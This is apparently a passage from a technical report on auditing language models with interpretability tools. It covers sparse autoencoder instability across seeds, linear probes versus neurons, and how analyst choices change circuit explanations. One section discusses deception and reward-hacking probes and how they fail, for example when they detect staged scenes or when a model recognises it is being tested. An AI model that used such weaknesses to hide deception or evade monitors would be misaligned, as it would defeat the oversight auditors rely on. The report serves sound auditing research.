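Two auditors who agree on every other setting can still get different dictionaries if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the weights from which an SAE starts training. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires first matching their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

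A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match at this level is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

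Features without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character sequences within longer words. An auditor using only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the first feature existed.

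Agreement between public SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities among them may partly come from the shared seed.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer these results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it and unstable if at most 5% did. About half of the features were stable and roughly a tenth were unstable.

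Removing stable features did much more harm than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The researchers removed random sets of each kind, taking out four times as many unstable features because these are active less often. The labels also differed. Among features whose labels scored well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, whereas "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

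Stability across seeds also distinguished a trained model from a randomised one, which label scores had failed to do. Features from a randomised GPT-2 could still get good label scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, but very few of them recurred across seeds.

This is reassuring for an auditor who wants to explain a model's usual behaviour, but less so for one looking for a hidden objective. The unstable features were active less often, and a feature that is active only in rare situations has little effect on average prediction whether or not it matters, so their small average effect does not make them safe to ignore.

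Individual unstable features rarely recurred across runs, but the space they spanned was largely the same each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that training with a different seed often produces different axes within the same region of activation space.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that some part of a model's activity varies only within a plane, and that two auditors train SAEs on it. Strengths cannot be negative, so each SAE uses four directions:

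- Auditor A's SAE learns (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).
- Auditor B's SAE learns the same four directions turned by 45 degrees, which are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

Both SAEs can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, with no more than two active features. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, the SAEs are also equally sparse on average. We therefore can't use the reconstruction error or the penalty to choose between them.

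The auditors would nevertheless describe the same activation differently. For the activation (1, 0), Auditor A finds one active feature with a strength of 1, and removing it leaves (0, 0). Auditor B finds two active features, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with a strength of 0.71. Removing the first leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has half the squared length of the original activation. If both auditors instead remove everything in the plane, they get the same result, (0, 0).

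The example also shows how much the number of shared features can depend on the matching threshold. Each of B's directions has a cosine similarity of 0.707 to its closest counterpart in A, so every feature counts as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7, but none does at 0.71. The best match can be worse in a space with more dimensions. For instance, the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a similarity of only 0.58 to each of the three axes.

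Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Shared planes can therefore produce unstable features, though the researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not show that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

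The real subspaces are also much larger than a plane. By one measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied an effective 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction. The subspaces from two runs can therefore overlap considerably by chance, and agreement on such a large subspace is weak evidence about any particular concept. An auditor would need a much smaller subspace, built around the features relevant to the claim.

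### Why several dictionaries fit equally well

The plane is a special case of a more general problem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse an idealised setting that should favour SAEs. Every concept is a direction, and concepts are so rare that they almost always occur one at a time. Suppose there are n concepts with directions w₁ to wₙ. Leaving out the offsets, as the researchers do, an SAE reconstructs them all perfectly if

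D σ(W wᵢ) = wᵢ for every i from 1 to n

Here W is the encoder, D the decoder and σ the sparsity rule. When the dictionary has more than n entries, these conditions do not determine W and D. Some solutions satisfy all of them even though none of their features matches a true concept. A dictionary can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still be wrong, even if the model stores its concepts exactly as the theory of SAEs assumes. A sparsity penalty can rule out some of the alternatives, but it can also favour a wrong one, as happens in absorption.

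Training may also stop at a solution that does not fit perfectly. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions are widespread. One of their examples has two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two dictionary entries. One entry responds to both concepts and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other is never active. The total squared error is 1, when it could be 0. But as long as the same entry stays active, adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. This non-uniqueness problem arises before anyone looks for a circuit, and circuits have a non-uniqueness problem of their own.

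The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some dictionary entries to the directions of concepts already known, for instance from labelled examples. On artificial data with 1,000 known concepts, it raised a TopK SAE's recovery rate for the concepts that were not anchored from 84.9% to 87.6%. The gain is modest, and the method helps least with concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Sparsity, layer and training text

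The choice of sparsity rule also affects how well dictionaries agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer of GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 features each. Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
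| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

With TopK, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on the small model Pythia 70M for each number of active features, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. Most features at 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

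Allowing fewer active features makes two dictionaries trained with different seeds more likely to agree, but it also encourages absorption, so both may miss the same examples of a concept. An auditor can therefore use agreement across seeds to show that a feature is reproducible, but needs other evidence to show that it is sensitive.

In the GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Stability also varies by layer, so good agreement at one layer does not imply good agreement at another. With 16,384 features, 22% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Pythia 160M did not follow this pattern, and with 65,536 features, 47% were unstable at its layer 7.

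The training text also affects how many features SAEs trained from different seeds share. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on text generated by the model with SAEs trained on instruction datasets, which were unlike the model's own training data. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of their features on the model's own text but 13% on the instruction dataset with the lowest overlap. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%. Self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text. For Llama 3.1 8B, two seeds shared just 9–11% of their features on each of the three datasets tested. Those SAEs were trained on 150 million tokens, far fewer than the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia 160M, which may explain part of the low overlap.

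In most of these comparisons, the SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes their features easier to match. Two auditors working separately would not usually share training data, so they should expect less agreement than these studies report.

### What an auditor should report

An auditor who relies on SAE features should state the exact model and layer, the text and number of tokens used to train the SAE, the sparsity rule, the number of active features per token, and the seed. The auditor should also report the number of live features alongside the dictionary size, because that number determines how rare a concept the SAE is likely to capture, and disclose how many SAEs the developer or auditor trained. Someone who trains ten and submits the one with the least alarming labels could describe its settings accurately and still mislead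 the regulator.

Researchers have proposed several ways to summarize agreement across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the average similarity of each feature to its best match, the share of features for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and a stricter measure, the share for which the encoder and decoder give the same match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure consistency routinely. They propose an average correlation between the dictionaries of different runs, and reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Such averages are useful for judging a training method, but an audit usually depends on a few features, and a "deception" feature may never recur even if the dictionary has 80% agreement overall.

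For each feature that supports a claim, the auditor should therefore report how many other runs contained a match and what threshold defined a match. A few runs support only weak conclusions. If a feature recurs in both of two further runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of recurring is at least 22%. Ten matches in ten runs raise that lower bound to 74%. The auditor would need 59 matches in 59 runs to show, with the same confidence, that the chance is at least 95%.

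Training dozens of SAEs on a large model may take too much compute. As a first check, Lim and colleagues predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours, with features in crowded regions more likely to recur. In Pythia 70M, the six statistics together ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but less well on GPT-2 or when trained on SAEs at an early stage of training and applied to later ones. An auditor could use it to decide which features to test with more seeds, but not to replace those tests.

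When a relevant feature does not recur across runs, the auditor can check whether it belongs to a subspace that does. To do this, the auditor collects the related features from one run and measures how much of the corresponding features from another run lies in the space they span, using a random subspace of the same dimension as a baseline. The auditor should then remove the whole subspace from the activation, leaving the rest in place, and compare the effect on the model's decisions across runs. If the effect is consistent, the auditor can report that information in this subspace influences the decision, without claiming that any one of its features is a unit the model itself uses.

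## Sparse features compared with linear probes and single neurons

An auditor who does not want the evidence to depend on someone's choice of dictionary can use a linear probe, which reads one property directly from the activation, or single neurons, which are already part of the model.

Suppose a bank's customer-service model may be misleading customers about fees. To build a probe, the auditor collects replies, marks each one as honest or misleading, and records the activation h for each. Training then finds weights w and an offset b that make this score high for misleading replies and low for honest ones:

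s = w · h + b

Unlike this probe, an SAE needs no marked examples. It produces candidate features, which may include one nobody thought to look for, such as a feature for customers who seem unlikely to complain. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so the auditor has to check what each feature means instead of marking examples. Single neurons need neither marked examples nor a second trained network, but the auditor still has to work out what each one means.

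### Detecting a known property

If SAE features match a model's real concepts, a probe built on them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one built on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The activations came from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The competing methods, which included an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the raw activations.

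The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task, because reporting the best of many SAEs would have overstated their performance. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on fresh test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

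SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement with any of three kinds of poor training data. The researchers tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which one answer was as rare as 5%, and sets with up to half of the labels flipped. The ordinary probe generally performed better in eight further tests where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

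One possible reason is that the sparsity rule discards weak signals. In the toy example with the activation (1.6, 1.3, 1.0), TopK set the entry for "this is a test" to zero, but a linear probe with weights (0.8, −0.6, 0) would still output 0.5.

SAE probes do have readable inputs. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods that don't use SAEs could also expose misleading correlations and faulty datasets.

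Some other studies favour SAE classifiers, but the result depends on what they are compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that SAE probes which combine features from many tokens lose part of their apparent advantage when the competing probe also combines activations from many tokens. Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in March 2025, and Seth and Sankarapu describe how its research shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more pragmatic methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from decomposing models completely and towards present-day safety work, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that the model does not put into words.

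An auditor with good labelled examples should therefore start with a probe on the raw activations, and a developer who prefers SAE features should show that they work at least as well as the probe. These results are weaker evidence about discovery, because each of the 113 tasks began with a known question.

### Steering as a test of labels

Steering means changing an activation to push the model's output in a chosen direction. An auditor can use it to test a feature's label causally. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label describes the feature's effect on the output as well as when the feature is active.

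*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while the steering method tries to introduce a concept into the text. GPT-4o then rates the text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

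Jørgensen and Hansen replied that better labels would change the result. They took labels from the tags that users give to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little sign of influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to *AxBench*'s result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better.

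The two results are compatible. When Jørgensen and Hansen drew 100 features at random and used their existing public labels, performance was largely consistent with *AxBench*. Their own method did better by using labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and by selecting the best pairs. Its success shows that some features do what their labels suggest, but not that a typical feature in a developer's file does. Encouragingly, leaving out the step that selected for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so good predictive labels were often good causal labels too.

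The success of prompting matters to a developer who wants to control a model, but it doesn't show an auditor which internal quantity the model uses. It is fairer to compare an SAE feature with a direction computed from labelled examples, like the one Karvonen and Marks used for race. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on controlling a model's output language in which such a direction scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

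Steering also has a weakness that affects every method based on directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. Anyone who claims that a direction "represents" a concept because adding it steers the model towards that concept should therefore report the strengths tested, and the auditor should check that the effect stays the same at strengths that occur when the model runs without steering.

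### How far to trust a deception probe

The most impressive probe results concern deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) described probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or cheating to obtain its reward.

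The AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones, without any threshold. To use the probe as an alarm, the auditor has to set a threshold, and the probe flags every response that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses flagged, and the catch rate is the share of deceptive responses flagged.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive responses when few false positives are allowed. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 catches only about 56% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. The catch rate at a fixed false positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC, but it depends on which honest responses are used to set the threshold. Ordinary conversation is easy to tell from deception, so a threshold set on it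 may produce more false positives on harder cases, such as fiction about liars.

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. The probe would flag 95 to 99 of these and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. That is acceptable if people review the flagged responses, but the number of flags does not measure how often the model deceives. How strongly the absence of a flag suggests honesty depends on the share of deceptive responses the probe catches, just as the value of an inactive SAE feature as evidence depends on the feature's sensitivity.

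The probe's catch rate may well be lower in ordinary use, because researchers usually have to stage deception to obtain labelled examples, for instance by instructing a model to lie or giving it a role with something to conceal. Every deceptive example is then also staged, so the probe may detect the staging rather than the deception.

A small example makes the problem concrete. Let one number in the activation be 1 when the model is deceiving someone and 0 otherwise, and let another be 1 when the scene is staged. In the training data, both are 1 for deceptive responses and 0 for honest ones. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data equally well. The usual penalty on large weights favours an even split:

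s = 0.5 × deception + 0.5 × staging

The probe gives every staged lie a score of 1 and every ordinary honest response a score of 0, so its AUROC on these responses is perfect. But an unstaged lie and an honest response in a staged scene both score 0.5, so no threshold can separate them.

Evaluation awareness can have the same effect as staging if the model recognises that the scenes used to produce the training examples are tests. The type of deception may also change, and a probe trained on false statements may miss a model that leaves out an important fact. Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on altered texts offer only limited reassurance because they covered changes such as translation, not the move from staged to spontaneous deception.

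An auditor can reduce the problem by adding honest responses in staged scenes to the training data, which in the toy example would force the weight on staging to zero. The auditor should also test the probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data and report the catch rate for each. For a hidden objective, however, nobody may have a confirmed example of the behaviour to test on. An SAE has the same difficulty, because the auditor still needs examples to test whether a "deception" feature detects real deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which automatically labelled SAE features were weak at detecting deception.

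### The return to single neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, so Anthropic (2023) argued that the single neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Several studies in 2026 challenged that view.

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. To test a circuit C, they let its neurons work normally and fixed all other neurons at their average activity. If M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

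(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with everything fixed, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit and letting the rest of the model run normally, which should bring the same ratio close to zero. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

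Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers had used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. These results came from subject-verb agreement, which is a narrow task, but Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that handled steps in a chain of facts, such as going from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

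In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures had grown from a single origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

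Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines. The unexplained share would still amount to 40,000–80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons, which has two million poles.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. As with SAE labels, this may overstate how precise the descriptions are, because random text contains few near misses. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from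 its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so an auditor would have more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

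Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as at what activates them. Each neuron has a fixed output vector wᵢ and an activation aᵢ, and the MLP adds their products to the residual stream:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. The neuron can look like a mixture of unrelated concepts if this shared output is overlooked, and its automatic label, which is based on when it is active, does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different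 texts, so this result does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single role.

### What neurons would change for an auditor

Using neurons instead of SAE features would remove several of the choices that make SAE evidence hard to compare. Two auditors with the same model have the same neurons, whatever their random seeds, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 is the same object for both. They don't have to choose a dictionary size, and the sum above reproduces the MLP's output with no reconstruction error.

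The descriptions would still depend on the analyst, who has to choose the texts, decide how strong an activation must be to count, and write the label. A harmful behaviour could also depend on weak activations in rare situations, and removing those activations would barely affect the average loss.

Neurons also cover only part of the model. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If so, an auditor could read the neurons directly but would still need probes or SAEs to read the residual stream, which carries information between layers. The evidence also comes from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies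 to their unpublished architectures, although some of it probably does.

Neurons have performed well in practical tests, but not well enough to replace probes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

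### Choosing a method for each claim

A probe on the raw activations is the best choice for a claim about how often a model does something that people can recognise and label. In the bank's case, the auditor could run the probe on a random sample of real conversations and have people check all the flagged replies and some of the unflagged ones. The human judgements would support the estimate of how often the model misleads customers, and the probe would reduce the work needed to find misleading replies.

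An auditor who does not know what to look for can use an SAE or a set of neurons to find candidates. Neurons are the better starting point when two parties must check the same object. An SAE may add concepts that are spread across many neurons or held in the residual stream. With either method, the auditor should then collect examples of the suspected behaviour and test it directly.

For a causal claim about a known concept such as race, a direction from labelled examples is simple to compute and has worked in realistic tests. Neurons have an advantage for claims about how the model carries out a step, because changing them introduces no reconstruction error that could distort the result.

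Capability claims rarely need internal evidence. An important exception is a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because a behavioural test could miss knowledge that is only hidden. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone such "unlearning" for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

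None of the three methods can establish that a hidden objective is absent. When a probe does not fire, that is evidence only against the kinds of deception on which someone has measured its detection rate, and the same limit applies to an inactive SAE feature. Neurons account for everything the MLPs compute, but to rule out a hidden objective, an auditor would have to understand what they do in combination, including in situations that no test has produced.

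## How an analyst's choices change a circuit explanation

Researchers use circuit discovery to study how the parts of a model work together to produce a decision, which labels for single neurons or features do not show. They search for the components and connections behind one behaviour. A circuit is attractive as audit evidence because an analyst can summarise it in a sentence, such as "a small group of components in the late layers produces this decision". But the analyst makes several choices to reach that summary, and another competent analyst might make different ones.

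### From a task to a circuit

The best-studied example is a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group supplies the right name, and another suppresses the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%.

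Researchers now usually automate the search, which leaves the analyst with five main decisions:

1. **The task.** The analyst writes a set of prompts that call for the behaviour, such as sentences like the one above with varied names and places.
2. **The corrupted input.** Each prompt gets a partner that lacks the information the task depends on. For IOI, the partner might be "When Paul and Lucy went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", in which no name is repeated.
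3. **The ablation rule.** This determines what a connection carries once the analyst has "removed" it.
4. **The metric.** The analyst needs a measure of how much a removal changes the output. One option is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Another is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which compares the probabilities p that the full model gives every possible next token with the probabilities q that the circuit gives them.
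5. **The threshold.** This sets how small a change the analyst will ignore.

A widely used algorithm, ACDC, then tests the connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than the threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. This is slow because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components when researchers map it this way. A faster family of methods, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of each removal by multiplying the change in the signal by the gradient of the metric.

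The shortcut can produce much less accurate circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size on a copying task. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while those from an EAP variant recovered 2–15%.

### What a removed connection carries

Analysts remove a connection by replacing its signal, because the connection always has to carry something. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resampling with its value from another prompt, usually the corrupted one.

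Suppose a connection sends 5.2 on the original prompt, 4.8 on the corrupted one and 5.0 on average, and the model adds this number to its output. Zero ablation changes the output by 5.2, resampling by 0.4 and mean ablation by 0.2. With a threshold of 1, the connection is part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

None of these answers is wrong. Most of the signal is the same on every prompt, and this constant part might mean "a name comes next". An analyst who uses zeros removes it and is asking how the model knows to produce a name at all, while one who uses resampling keeps it and is asking how the model picks the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, and concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". One of the transformer's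 connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which do not vary between inputs, so the connection was essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling.

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated components or individual connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or resampled values, and whether they did so at every token or only at tokens outside the circuit's specified positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

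The faithfulness score even depended on whether the analyst averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. An auditor who reads that a circuit is "89% faithful" therefore also needs the formula.

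### Choosing the better of two circuits

When two analysts submit different circuits, an auditor could prefer the one with the higher faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this picks the better circuit. They based the score on KL divergence and separately measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, always using resampling. They made rival circuits by swapping some connections in published circuits for others, so that size could not explain the differences.

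With resampling, the circuit that did worse on the yardstick got the higher score in 4.4–7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. The rate was higher, at 13.2–24.4%, for circuits found by four discovery algorithms. In a task called Greater-Than, the model has to complete a later year than the one in the prompt, and the yardstick was the share of valid completions. Switching to zero ablation on this task raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

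Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to ablation giving the remaining parts inputs that they would never receive in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it handles those inputs. When the researchers restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed. But the 53.4% figure partly measures how much two ablation rules disagree, because the standard of comparison itself used resampling. The toy example above shows why the rules might disagree. Some disagreement would occur even with a single rule, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get more of the final answers wrong.

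### One model, one task, 15,840 analyses

These experiments vary one or two choices and examine a circuit's structure or score. A regulator would read only the statement that an analyst derives from the circuit, and two different circuits might well lead to the same statement. A pre-registered experiment from August 2026 measured how often this happens, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It crossed seven choices in a grid of 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices. Every option came from a published implementation.

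A fixed program then used each circuit's size and the layers containing most of it to write a statement of the kind that the EU AI Act's technical documentation calls for. No person or language model interpreted the circuits, so any disagreement between statements came from the earlier choices. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement.

The flip rate F is the chance that two specifications drawn at random lead to different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

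F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The fraction is the chance that both draws give the same statement. With N in the thousands, it is almost exactly the sum of the squared shares. The most common statement had a share of 41.1% and the next 28.5%, which contribute 0.169 and 0.081. These two shares put F between 0.67 and 0.75, depending on how the other 30.4% is divided. The published value is 0.7316, so the remaining statements add only about 0.018 to the chance of a match. For their contribution to be that small, there must be at least five of them. An F of 0.7316 means that two analysts with different defensible settings would disagree 73% of the time.

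The two most common statements differ on a basic point. The most common placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. In at least 23% of pairs (2 × 0.411 × 0.285), one analyst would name the early layers and the other the late ones.

Standardising a single choice helped less than one might hope:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
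| None | 0.732 |
| Metric used to judge the circuit | 0.594 |
| Ablation rule | 0.701 |
| Objective used to score connections | 0.702 |
| Threshold | 0.707 |
| Corrupted input | 0.709 |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.723 |
| Random seed | 0.731 |

The seed made almost no difference here, although it strongly affects an SAE's features. Each row of the table fixes only one choice, so the table may understate what a standard that fixed several could achieve. The interaction between the ablation rule and the corrupted input accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, so the size can still vary if only one of them is fixed.

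### How much of the disagreement is about size

Size mattered more than any single choice in the grid. The specifications produced circuits of ten different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections, and 60% of the circuits were either the smallest or the largest size. If the statement mentions size, circuits this different will produce different statements. When the researcher compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.275. When the statement also omitted size and named only the layers, the rate was 0.271, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.255 to 0.286.

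The 27% flip rate, though much less alarming than 73%, averages large and small circuits that behaved very differently. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections never flipped, as all circuits of the same size produced the same statement. They also explain little, since 10,000 connections are almost a third of the model. Among the smaller circuits, which an analyst would want to present, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58% depending on size, and was about 45% across all equal-size pairs with 2,000 connections or fewer.

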